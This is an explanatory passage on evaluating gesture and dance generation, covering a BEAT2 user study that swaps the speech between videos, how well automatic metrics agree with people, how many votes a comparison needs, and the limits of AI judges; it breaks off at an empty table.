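Votes that depend only on which motion looks better mostly cancel out across a whole system, because each piece of motion appears in some pairs as the match and in others as the mismatch, but they push all scores towards 50%. Suppose raters who attend to fit choose the matched video 75% of the time, and a fifth of all votes depend only on which motion looks better. The score is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. Recorded motion has the highest score and so loses the most, which makes the gap between recorded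 and generated motion look smaller than it is.

Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, removed this influence by swapping the speech instead of the motion. Both videos show the same movements, one with the matching speech and one with speech from another clip, so the look of the motion cannot favour either. Both speech clips come from the same speaker, and every clip appears equally often as the match and the mismatch, so a pleasant voice or an interesting sentence gives no advantage.

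The researchers built the test on BEAT2, the collection of recorded speech and motion that gesture researchers use most often. They chose 108 clips of 7 to 12 seconds, because shorter clips often contained no gestures and longer ones were hard to watch attentively to the end. Each clip consists of complete sentences, and they removed clips in which the recorded body flickered or passed through itself.

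The visuals are also designed to keep raters' attention on the gestures. The frame ends at the knees because generated characters often slide their feet, which would draw most of the raters' attention. A white mask covers the face because BEAT2 has no gaze data and its lip movements are inaccurate.

For realism, raters compared pairs of silent videos and answered "In which video does the character gesture more like a real person?" Nagy and colleagues used pairs instead of the eight sliders because raters agree more when making comparisons. They converted the votes to Bradley–Terry ratings, as Arena does for chatbots. For fit, raters answered "In which video do the character's movements fit the speech better?" Both studies offered five answers, from "left clearly better" to "right clearly better".

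A clear preference counted as two votes and a slight preference as one. If 30 raters clearly prefer the matched video, 25 slightly prefer it, 15 see no difference, 20 slightly prefer the mismatched one and 10 clearly prefer it, the matched video gets 62.5% of simple votes but 66% of weighted ones. Scores from this test and from 2022 are therefore not on quite the same scale.

Each rater judged 25 pairs in about 25 minutes for £5.25. Four of the pairs were attention checks, in which a message appeared only after a few seconds, to catch people who stopped watching early. Raters who failed one check had their votes excluded, and those who failed two were also not paid.

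### Published claims and a common test

Before running the test, Nagy and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on gesture systems from leading graphics and computer vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. Most measured realism and fit in the way that failed in 2020, by showing videos from different systems and changing only the question. None used mismatched speech or controlled for the quality of the motion in any other way. Several reported that their systems' gestures fitted the speech nearly as well as real people's gestures did, or better.

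The papers also gave little evidence of which system was best. The 26 systems form 325 pairs, and human raters had compared only 19 of these directly. Ten of those comparisons involved simple baseline systems published with a dataset.

Six research teams then trained their published systems on BEAT2, or supplied versions already trained on it. They submitted five attempts at every clip so that no team could submit only its best. The first round collected more than 16,000 votes from over 600 people. The table compares the updated results, which draw on 20,000 votes, with the original claims about each system's fit.

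| System | Realism rating | Fit in the new test (chance is 50%) | Fit in the original paper, compared with recorded motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion | 1118 | 73.9% | – |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 49.5% | 2.97 against 3.53 out of 5, for meaning |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 49.1% | Preferred to the recording 44.6% of the time |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 60.0% | 4.47 against 4.61 out of 5 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 57.3% | 0.41 against 0.37, for meaning |
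| AMUSE | 818 | 51.8% | 35% wins, 52% losses, for timing |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 60.9% | About 4.1 against 4.2 out of 5 |

The original claims about realism held up for four of the six systems. By the rating formula, ConvoFusion, RAG-Gesture, HoloGest and Semantic Gesticulator would each win 41% to 45% of votes against the recordings, close to what some of their papers had reported. Silent BEAT2 clips now barely separate these four, which is another case of saturation. AMUSE would win about 15% and DiffuseStyleGesture about 8%, although both papers had reported results level with recorded motion.

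The systems rank very differently on fit. DiffuseStyleGesture had by far the least realistic motion but tied for the best fit among the six, while the two systems with the most realistic motion scored no better than chance on fit. HoloGest's paper reported a clear lead in fit over DiffuseStyleGesture, 4.47 to 3.91, but the lead disappeared when motion realism was held constant. The simplest explanation is that raters in the earlier study gave HoloGest higher fit scores because its motion looked better.

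Some of the other differences may come from changes that the teams made for the new test:

- Semantic Gesticulator ran without the component that selects meaningful gestures for the words, so its 57.3% says little about the full system.
- AMUSE does not animate the lower body and produces only ten-second clips. Its team added motionless legs and blended two clips for longer sentences.
- DiffuseStyleGesture's output went through a conversion between body formats that may have made its motion look worse.

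RAG-Gesture provides the strongest evidence against a published claim, because it was trained on BEAT2 from the start and needed no changes. It includes a step that looks up example gestures suited to the words, yet raters could not tell which speech its gestures belonged to. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people preferred it to real motion 44.6% of the time, because that test compared its gestures with a person's, while this one compared them with the same gestures on other speech. But the new result does rule out a good match with the words as the reason for those votes, at least on these clips.

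### The reasons raters ticked

A vote for one video doesn't show why the rater chose it, so the BEAT2 test follows each choice with a list of possible reasons. The rater ticks one or more, or writes in another. Researchers first used this method, called JUICE (from "justify their choice"), for generated video.

| Study | Reasons offered |
|---|---|
| Realism | Unrealistic motion, such as glitches or limbs passing through the body; smoothness; amount and intensity of motion; recognisable gestures |
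| Fit | Rhythm and timing; emphasis on the right parts of the speech; content and meaning; emotion |

In the fit study, raters ticked rhythm and timing far more often than any other reason, for every system and for the recordings. They ticked the other three reasons at similar rates. Raters also ticked rhythm most when they chose the video with the wrong speech, so their answers show what they paid attention to but don't prove that they judged it correctly.

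The choice of clips probably contributed to this result, because the researchers did not look for sentences with strong emotion or meaningful gestures. About 59% of the clips contained at least one gesture that BEAT2's annotators had marked as meaningful, more than in ordinary speech. But one such gesture can pass quickly among many rhythmic ones.

In the realism study, raters comparing the four best systems with the recordings ticked smoothness, amount of motion and recognisable gestures about equally often. Raters ticked "unrealistic motion" mostly against AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture. This suggests that raters vote on visible glitches when there are any and consider subtler qualities only when there are none.

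To the researchers' surprise, raters did not tick "recognisable gestures" more often in favour of real people than of generated motion, although critics have long described generated gestures as well-timed hand waving without meaning. The systems may have improved, or raters may not have understood the phrase, which the researchers suggest rewording.

### A system level with the recordings

After the first round, the researchers added a model from the team behind Seamless Interaction, a separate collection of recorded conversations. The model had trained on that collection and had never seen BEAT2. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* gives the results in its supplement:

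| Source of the motion | Realism rating (95% interval) | Fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion | 1118 (1100–1136) | 73.9% (71–76%) |
| Seamless | 1112 (1094–1130) | 75.1% (71–79%) |

The model matched real people on both questions. Before that, no system in the three challenges or on BEAT2 had scored above about 62% on fit. Nagy and colleagues call the result a breakthrough, and it overturns their first-round conclusion that systems were still far from fitting gestures to speech.

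The intervals allow a true difference of a few points in either direction, so the result is a tie but doesn't prove that the two are equal. It also doesn't explain why the model did so well. At the GENEA Challenges, every team trained on the same recordings, so differences between scores came from the methods. The Seamless model differed in both design and training data, and one system is not enough to separate their effects.

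BEAT2's recordings also set a low ceiling, because they contain capture errors and the speakers vary in how much and how aptly they gesture. A system can match them and still gesture less well than an expressive speaker. Researchers will need better recordings or harder questions to measure further progress.

### Gestures that suit any sentence

The matched–mismatched test measures specificity, meaning how much better a gesture suits its own speech than other speech. If a system's gestures suited every sentence equally well, raters would have no reason to prefer the matched video, and the system would score 50%, the same as one whose gestures suited nothing.

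Real gestures are partly like this. Human movement combines slow and fast rhythms, so a relaxed beat of the hands can seem in time with many sentences. A gesture that shows the size of a fish suits few other sentences. The test may therefore detect a meaningful gesture more easily than a well-timed one. But meaningful gestures are much rarer, so rhythm probably still decides most votes, as the tick-boxes suggest.

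A high score for fit doesn't guarantee good gestures either. A character that jerked its arm on every stressed syllable would be easy to match with its speech but unpleasant to watch. The realism test might catch this, but its videos are silent, so raters can't tell when a movement is too much for the sentence. Nagy and colleagues accept that people don't really perceive realism and fit separately, because whether a movement looks natural depends on what the person is saying. To find out how a character comes across as a whole, a developer still has to show it talking, with sound, and ask raters for their overall impression.

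The score also combines rhythm, emphasis, meaning and emotion. In 2020 a system that used only the sound of the speech, not the words, got one of the higher fit scores, which made the organisers doubt that their question had captured meaning. Swapping the speech doesn't solve this, because a random replacement differs from the original in everything except the speaker. Nagy and colleagues suggest choosing clips that contain meaningful gestures, or pairing clips that differ in emotion. A more precise test would keep the words the same and change only the delivery, with one actor recording a sentence angrily and then cheerfully. If raters could still tell which recording the gestures belonged to, they could not be relying on the meaning of the words, though they might be relying on rhythm, since angry speech has different timing.

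## Gestures and dance: automatic measures of realism, rhythm and diversity

The BEAT2 study needed 20,000 votes to rank a handful of gesture systems. A developer who trains dozens of versions of one system can't pay for that each time, so developers rely on automatic metrics between user studies. Motion is convenient to measure automatically because a clip is already a list of numbers, the position of each joint in each frame, so a program can calculate how fast a hand moves without an encoder.

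### Smoothness and speed

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A trembling hand has high jerk even if it stays in one place. Researchers average the magnitudes of acceleration and jerk over all joints and frames, then check how close the averages for generated motion are to those for recorded human motion. They don't aim for zero because a character that never moves has no jerk.

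A speed histogram records how much of the time a joint spends in each range of speeds. To compare a system's histogram with that of recorded people, researchers use the Hellinger distance, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two shares of time in speed range i:

H = √(1 − Σ √(aᵢ × bᵢ))

Suppose recorded hands move slowly half the time and fast the other half, while generated hands move slowly 90% of the time and fast 10%. The Hellinger distance between the two speed histograms is then H = √(1 − √0.45 − √0.05) = 0.32. Identical histograms give 0, and histograms with no overlap give 1.

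These measures don't capture where the hands go, so a character that waved its arms at random but at typical speeds would score very well.

### Distance to the recorded motion

The average distance between generated and recorded joints penalizes good gestures that differ from the actor's. It can also favor a system that produces no movement. In *Speech Gesture Generation from the Trimodal Context* (2020), the error on held-out speech was lowest early in training, when the system produced only a motionless average pose.

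That paper also introduced the Fréchet gesture distance (FGD), which applies the formula behind FID to motion. No standard encoder existed for gestures, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a clip, on about three hours of motion capture. Other teams have since trained their own encoders, so FGD scores from different papers are usually not comparable. Nagy and colleagues warn that the metric is only as good as its encoder and the data behind it.

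To validate FGD, the researchers showed 30 people pairs of videos from ten versions of their systems and from real speakers. The table shows how often each measure gave the better score to the video the raters chose. Guessing would match the raters 50% of the time.

| Question | Joint error | FGD | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 37.7% | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| Which is more human-like? (silent) | 48.2% | 59.6% | 78.8% |
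| Which suits the speech better? | 32.8% | 70.2% | 94.4% |

Joint error was worse than guessing on all three questions. FGD's 70.2% for fit is surprising because its formula doesn't include the speech. FGD probably scored this high because raters gave better-looking motion higher marks for fit, as they did in the first GENEA Challenge.

Adding sudden jumps to a few frames of real gestures also hardly raised FGD, because the autoencoder had learned to smooth the jumps away. People notice such jumps easily, and FGD matched raters' judgments only 53.5% of the time on these clips.

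### Validation on the 2022 challenge

*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* tested five measures against the realism ratings from the 2022 GENEA Challenge. For each measure, the organisers ranked the systems by their distance from the recorded motion and compared this ranking with the one from human ratings. A perfect measure would have a Kendall's tau of −1 with the ratings, because realism should fall as distance grows.

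| Measure | Full body | Upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Average jerk | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Average acceleration | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Speed histogram | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Canonical correlation with the recording | −0.36 | 0.11 |
| FGD | −0.49 | −0.51 |

Only the two FGD values were statistically significant. The simpler measures can be badly misleading. The full-body system FSB had the jerk closest to the recordings' (27,200 against 31,300), and its acceleration and speed histogram were among the three closest, but raters gave it a median of 30 out of 100. FSC had a jerk of only 5,130 but a median of 53. Some of the recordings' jerk may come from tracking faults, in which case the comparison penalises smooth systems for lacking them.

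Even the result for FGD is weaker than it looks, because the calculation includes the recorded motion, which has a distance of zero by definition and which people rated second overall. Without it, tau weakens to −0.42 for the full body and −0.45 for the upper body, and neither value is significant at the 5% level. FGD can also be badly wrong about a single system. USN, rated fourth of the ten upper-body systems, had an FGD of 194, while no other system exceeded 29. *Motion-example-controlled Co-speech Gesture Generation Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) calls FGD the metric closest to human perception. That may be true, but the other metrics match human ratings poorly.

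The organisers did not test jerk, acceleration, histograms or FGD against the ratings of fit, because these measures do not depend on which motion goes with which speech. Shuffling the soundtracks of 40 clips of real gestures would leave all four measures unchanged, since the motion would be the same. Raters in the 2020 challenge, however, gave real gestures much lower scores for fit when the speech was mismatched.

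Canonical correlation does depend on the pairing. It finds the linear transformations that best correlate the generated poses with the recorded ones, so a system that reproduces the actor's movements at half size can still score well. Its tau with fit was −0.49 for the upper body (significant) and −0.38 for the full body (not significant). Both figures include the recordings, which match themselves perfectly.

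### Beat alignment

Beat alignment measures rhythm. A program marks a motion beat wherever the joints briefly slow down, for example at the end of a stroke of the hand, and marks speech or music beats from the sound. The score is

beat alignment = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the time from each motion beat to the nearest beat in the sound, and σ sets how much error is tolerated.

Suppose σ is 0.1 seconds, speech beats fall at 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, and the character's hands have beats at 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0 seconds. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, which give 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and the score is their average, 0.58. The size and meaning of the gestures don't affect the score, and a character that twitched once, exactly on a speech beat, and then stood still would score 1.

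Some researchers average over the beats in the sound instead, which creates the opposite problem, because a character that shakes constantly has a motion beat near every sound beat and so scores well. Tseng, Castellon and Liu (2022) point out in *EDGE*, a paper on dance generation, that each version gives low scores to some good dances. Suppose the music has a beat every half second and σ is again 0.1. A dancer who moves on every second beat scores 1 if the program averages over motion beats but 0.5 if it averages over music beats. A dancer who moves twice per beat scores about 0.52 if it averages over motion beats and 1 if it averages over music beats.

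### Semantic recall and the six BEAT2 systems

Semantic-relevance gesture recall (SRGR) is meant to measure whether gestures suit the meaning of the words. It calculates the share of joints within a set distance of the actor's, giving more weight to moments that annotators marked as meaningful. If the actor shows the size of a fish with both hands and the system shows it with one, the missing hand counts as an error.

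*BEAT* (2022), which introduced SRGR, tested it with 160 people who rated how varied and how attractive gestures were. For attractiveness, they had to judge the motion and ignore what was said. The study therefore did not check whether SRGR scores match people's judgments of meaning.

Nagy and colleagues calculated these metrics for the six systems in their first BEAT2 test. The table sets them beside the updated human scores.

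| Source of the motion | Realism rating | FGD (lower is better) | SRGR (higher is better) | Fit | Beat alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion | 1118 | 0 | 1 | 73.9% | 0.645 |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 0.600 | 0.448 | 49.5% | 0.611 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 0.515 | 0.427 | 49.1% | 0.648 |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 0.625 | 0.469 | 60.0% | 0.539 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 57.3% | 0.681 |
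| AMUSE | 818 | 0.785 | 0.394 | 51.8% | 0.757 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 7.110 | 0.312 | 60.9% | 0.608 |

FGD separated the four realistic systems from the other two but did not predict the order of those four, whose ratings were nearly tied.

Nagy and colleagues treat the beat-alignment value closest to that of the recordings as the best. RAG-Gesture almost exactly matched the recordings' value, yet human raters gave its gestures the lowest score for fit. AMUSE had the highest value, but its figures are unreliable because its motion jumps where clips were joined.

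The reported tau between beat alignment and fit is 0.5, but the scores in the table suggest that this figure uses each system's distance from the recordings' value. If so, the correlation is in the wrong direction, because systems further from the recordings tended to fit the speech better. Tau is −0.33 when calculated from the beat alignment scores themselves.

SRGR was designed to measure meaning, but it had a tau of 0.73 with realism and −0.14 with fit. This may be because a system whose poses stay close to the actor's is likely to look human, whatever its gestures mean.

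None of these correlations is statistically significant. Six systems make 15 pairs, and a metric must order at least 14 of them as people do for its correlation to be significant at the 5% level. SRGR matched people on 13 pairs for realism. The table can show that a metric fails on a particular system, as beat alignment does on RAG-Gesture, but it can't establish that any metric works.

### Newer measures of meaning

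Milkin, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, used single clips to get more data points. They had 101 people rate 15 ten-second passages, chosen because they were rich in meaningful gestures, each performed by four systems and by the original speaker. One group rated silent videos for human-likeness, diversity and absence of animation errors, and another rated videos with sound for timing and match to the content.

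No single metric explained all five ratings. The semantic score, which compares an embedding of the words with an embedding of the motion, did not correlate significantly with any of them. Beat alignment did better here than on the six BEAT2 systems. It ranked the four systems as people did for timing, except for one reversed pair. But these raters scored each video directly, with no mismatched speech as a control, so the quality of the motion may have influenced their answers.

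Milkin and colleagues also propose a metric called Semantic Gesture Preservation. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, watches the moments at which the actor made a meaningful gesture and classifies what the generated character does there. The score is

1 − (moments classified as plain beats) / (all such moments)

The character may use a different gesture from the actor's, which removes SRGR's main flaw. But the formula subtracts only beats, so a character that stood still would get a perfect 1 if the judge labelled its moments "none".

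The new metric agreed better than the semantic score with the ratings from videos with sound. It is harder to say whether it measures meaning, because the raters' scores for timing and content had a correlation of 0.974, so these ratings can't show that a metric has captured one and not the other. Combining several metrics improved agreement with all five ratings, and Milkin and colleagues want to see this tested on more systems.

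### Why more diversity is not always better

Researchers measure three kinds of diversity in motion. Within a clip, they calculate how far the poses stray from the average pose. Across clips, they average the difference between every pair of clips. *Super Star* (2026), a paper on interactive digital characters, still uses this measure. Across attempts, they run a system several times on the same speech and compare the results.

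All three can rise when motion gets worse. If a system keeps a character's hand in the same place in every clip, the difference between clips is zero. If the hand instead shakes at random, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres along each axis, the average difference between two clips rises to about 2.3 centimetres per axis. This raises the score, although the character still makes no gestures.

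Large movements raise the score too. In the *BEAT* study, people found gestures from the Seq2Seq system more varied than those from A2G, but A2G scored higher because it moved its arms further. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) reports variation in speed without specifying whether high or low is better, since a high value can mean richer or excessive movement.

Recorded human motion is a more sensible target for diversity within a clip. On BEAT2 it scored 8.3, and five of the six systems scored higher, at 8.9 to 11.0. Variation across attempts has no such target, because the dataset has only one recording of each performance. The metric can still detect a system that hardly varies. DiffuseStyleGesture scored 0.001 across its five attempts, compared with 0.011 to 0.020 for the other systems.

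### Dance metrics beside human preferences

Dance systems generate movement from music, and researchers usually evaluate them with Fréchet distances, beat alignment, diversity and a check on foot movement. Tseng and colleagues compared these metrics with human preferences when they introduced their own system, EDGE. They had 147 people judge 11,610 pairs of dances by which "looked and felt better overall". The comparison covered Bailando, FACT and EDGE at two settings of guidance, which ties the dance more closely to the music.

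| Source of the dance | Human rating | Beat alignment | Diversity of movement | Diversity of poses | Foot score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE, strong guidance | 1751 | 0.26 | 9.48 | 5.72 | 1.54 |
| Real dancers | 1653 | 0.24 | 10.61 | 7.48 | 1.33 |
| EDGE, weak guidance | 1601 | 0.27 | 10.58 | 7.62 | 1.65 |
| Bailando | 1397 | 0.23 | 7.92 | 7.72 | 1.75 |
| FACT | 1325 | 0.22 | 10.85 | 6.14 | 2.25 |

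Both versions of EDGE scored higher on beat alignment than the weaker systems, which matches people's ratings. But both also scored higher than real dancers, and the version people preferred scored lower than the other. Bailando scored lower than real dancers even though its training rewarded beat alignment. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the metric stops being meaningful once systems approach human quality.

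FACT had the most diverse movement, more than real dancers, and the lowest human rating. Earlier researchers had found that jittery dances can score higher on diversity than real ones, so Tseng and colleagues argue that a system should match real dancers' diversity instead of maximising it. The version of EDGE that people liked best was less diverse than real dance on both measures. Image generators show the same trade-off between human preference and diversity under strong guidance.

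The Fréchet distances did worst. The pose-based distance from the training dances was 12.75 for FACT, 23.08 for EDGE and 24.82 for Bailando. Real dances held back from training scored 41.4, so real dance ranked last and FACT, the least popular system, ranked first. Scores on a second version, based on movement, got worse later in EDGE's training, while raters found the dances better and better. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the small test set and the hand-designed features used in place of an encoder.

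Their foot score matched human ratings most closely. It multiplies the body's acceleration by the speed of each foot, because a dancer needs a planted foot to push off. The score and the raters in the table disagree on the order of only one pair. The raters preferred the best version of EDGE to the real dancers, while the score ranked the real dancers higher. When other raters were asked which dance looked more physically plausible, they chose the real dancers over EDGE 59% of the time, which agrees with the score. The score would fail on a handstand, because it assumes that only feet touch the ground.

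These metrics remain in use. *Not Like Transformers* (2026) reports a Fréchet distance, the foot score and beat alignment alongside a user study. *MACE-Dance* (2025) claims that such metrics closely match its user study, in which people preferred its system on every question, by 50% to 65.1%. Its system also led on beat alignment, diversity and a Fréchet distance. Agreement about one clear winner is weak evidence, however, because the metrics might still rank the other systems incorrectly.

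### Critics trained on human choices

Other researchers train a network on human judgements, as speech researchers do with MOS predictors. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) introduced one called MotionCritic. Ten trained annotators saw four generated versions of the same action, each two and a half seconds long, and picked the most natural one. They answered 18,260 such questions. On 312 questions that all ten answered, they were unanimous 82% of the time.

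Each answer gives three pairs of motions, each with a better and a worse one. The network scores every motion, and training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.

The researchers then counted how often each metric gave the better score to the motion that people had preferred, first on new clips from the same generator and then on clips from a different one.

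| Metric | Same generator | Different generator |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Contact between body and ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Foot score from EDGE | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Joint error | 62.7% | 58.4% |

Jerk does better here than in the GENEA Challenge, probably because four attempts at one short action differ mainly in their glitches. MotionCritic also ranked real recordings in the same order as a new panel of five people, whereas a Fréchet distance did not. The recordings MotionCritic scored lowest turned out to be faulty.

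*PP-Motion* (2025) adds labels from a physics simulator to the human choices. A metric trained on both agreed with people better than one trained on human choices alone, which suggests that people judge how natural a movement is partly by whether a body could perform it.

*Skeleton2Stage* (2026) used MotionCritic, which was trained on other kinds of action, to compare dance systems. It reported scores of 2.26 for its own system, −4.10 for EDGE, −4.87 for FACT and −9.88 for Bailando. On a Fréchet distance, EDGE did slightly better than the new system. Tseng and colleagues' raters also preferred EDGE to the two older systems, but they preferred Bailando to FACT, the reverse of MotionCritic's ranking. The bones of Bailando's dancers change length by up to 20% during a dance, which may affect MotionCritic's scores more than it affected the raters' judgments. MotionCritic receives only the motion,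 so it gives a dance the same score whatever music is playing.

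## When to run a user study, and how large

A metric's score is cheap but may be wrong, while a user study is expensive and may still be too small to show anything.

### Choosing between a metric and a study

Five steps settle most cases:

1. Write down the claim. A program can check that a new version has fewer glitches than the last one. Only listeners can show that a voice sounds human, because that is a claim about perception.
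2. Look for evidence that the metric agrees with people on similar systems. VBench misjudged many videos drawn by code, a kind it was not designed for. Old evidence may no longer hold either, since GenEval's agreement with people fell as image generators changed.
3. Find out whether any developer trained a system on the metric or used it to pick outputs. If so, the metric probably overrates that system.
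4. Compare the gap between the systems with the metric's usual errors. A large gap on a metric that has not saturated is probably real, but a small gap between two good systems needs human raters.
5. If the claim needs people, calculate how many ratings it takes before collecting any. If the number is out of reach, make a weaker claim.

Metrics are usually enough for tuning one system, because its successive versions are mostly alike and a metric's bias affects them about equally. They are also good at catching faults. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that the metrics of the time only weakly reflected human ratings of generated text, but still helped developers find cases where a system did badly.

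A metric can be more accurate than a small user study. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain that human ratings are right on average but vary a lot, while a metric's scores are biased but vary little. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT, BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in the output and the reference, picked the better system as accurately as a human study with 600 ratings per system.

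That result did not carry over to summarisation, where BERTScore disagreed with people on 33.0% of 136 pairs of systems, compared with 10.2% of the translation pairs. A developer who had seen only the translation results would have overestimated how well it agrees with people on summaries.

Wei and Jia also suggest that metrics may be the only guide when systems are very close in quality. BERTScore differences were significant for more than half of the pairs of translation systems where human ratings were inconclusive. But a significant difference only means that the same system would score higher again on new sentences, which could also happen if the metric is biased towards that system.

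### How many votes a comparison needs

Suppose people prefer system A to system B 55% of the time. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the study's power) with a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equal systems. The number of votes n follows in four steps:

1. With n independent votes, A's share varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n.
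2. To be significant, the share has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations away from 50%.
3. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it.
4. So 0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, which gives √n = 28 and n = 784.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the general formula, where δ is the distance from 50%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 4δ²

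For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. Halving δ takes four times as many votes.

| True preference | Equivalent lead in Bradley–Terry rating | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 points | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 points | 196 | 263 |
| 70% | 147 points | 50 | 66 |

The formula's sample size excludes ties. If a quarter of votes are ties, the researcher has to collect about 1,050 votes to get 785 that count.

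A study that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. With 100 votes, a researcher would detect a true 55% preference only about one time in six. To claim that two systems are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then collect enough votes for the whole confidence interval to fit within that margin.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the preference. If 28 of 50 people choose A, for example, the estimate is 56% and the full study needs about 730 votes for 90% power. But with 50 votes the margin of error is 14 points, so the true preference could be from 42% to 70%. A pilot can show that a difference is large, but when the difference is small, it is safer to base the size of the full study on the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

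Among 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, Lee found six where the preference was within 10 points of even. A typical pair among these six needed about 500 votes for 90% power. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-bench, which has 80 fixed questions. A fixed set of prompts can therefore make a difference easier to detect, but the result applies only to that kind of prompt.

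### Why repeated votes count for less

The calculation assumes independent votes, but votes by the same person tend to be alike. A listener who dislikes one voice may vote against it 20 times. If each rater gives m votes and two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 40 raters give 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1. The 800 votes are then worth 800/2.9, or about 276 independent votes. Reaching 785 would take about 114 raters at 20 votes each. However many votes one rater gives, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent votes, here ten, so recruiting more raters helps more than asking each for more votes.

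Ratings of the same item are also correlated. If 100 people all judge the same clip, you learn a lot about that clip but little about the system. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends mixed-effects models, which account for these correlations by including a separate term for each rater and each item.

Scoring on a scale can take even more of raters' time than voting. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a one-point difference on WMT's 0–100 scale with 95% power would take about 10,000 ratings or more, even if every annotator were perfectly consistent, because scores also vary with how hard each sentence is to translate. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

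Researchers can remove part of this variation by rating both systems on the same inputs. In six sets of WMT ratings, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* found that using different inputs for the two systems would have required 16% to 181% more ratings for the same precision.

### How far to rely on AI judges

Many researchers want AI judges to replace some or all of the raters. A judge can apply the same instructions to 100,000 outputs and costs far less than people. It can also be better than untrained raters, for example at judging errors in English–Russian translations. Several recent studies report close agreement between AI judges and people. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people and an AI judge scored the reasoning behind 170 forecasts on a scale of 1 to 5. Their scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's.

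The last figure is less impressive than it sounds. If people gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, a judge that always answered 4 would never be more than one point off.

Agreement between AI judges and people also varies widely by task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared them on 20 sets of ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o reached 0.78 for recipes but only 0.17 and 0.22 for translations from WMT 2023. It reached 0.54 and 0.63 for translations from 2020, perhaps because those translation systems differed more in quality. Newer models would probably do better, but high agreement on one task is still weak evidence of agreement on another.

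AI judges are not always consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. About 45% of the variation in the scores came from a model giving the same answer different scores on different runs.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the mistakes the model makes every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated that ten judgments of an item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding other models may not help much, because they share many errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites research in which a large panel of AI judges was worth only a few independent votes.

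Running a statistical test directly on an AI judge's scores is a more serious problem, because it can show differences that human ratings don't. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example using 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. Six AI judges scored the essays, and their average scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a random sample (kappa = 0.66). A test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained raters for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low.

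Small biases like these barely lower agreement, but a test on hundreds of essays can detect them, and they then look like differences in quality. Scoring more essays makes a false finding more likely, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a judge with little random noise agrees well with people but also repeats its own bias consistently.

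### Combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores

Prediction-powered inference corrects for this bias without giving up the cheap scores. People rate a random sample of the items, and the metric or AI judge scores all of them. Then

estimate = metric's average on all items + average of (human rating − metric score) on the rated items

Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 clips an average score of 4.2. People rate 100 of those clips and give them an average of 3.6, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 4.1. The judge's scores are 0.5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 clips is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. The human ratings alone would have given 3.6. The corrected estimate is higher because the judge scored the sample 0.1 below the full set, which suggests that people happened to get slightly worse clips.

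The correction removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the estimate noisier. Researchers can prevent this by giving the judge's information a weight w:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the rated items)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula. You can estimate the best weight from the rated items, and it is close to zero for a useless judge. The table shows how many human ratings the 100 real ones are equivalent to, assuming the judge's scores vary as much as people's do.

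| Correlation between judge and people | Worth with a weight of 1 | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
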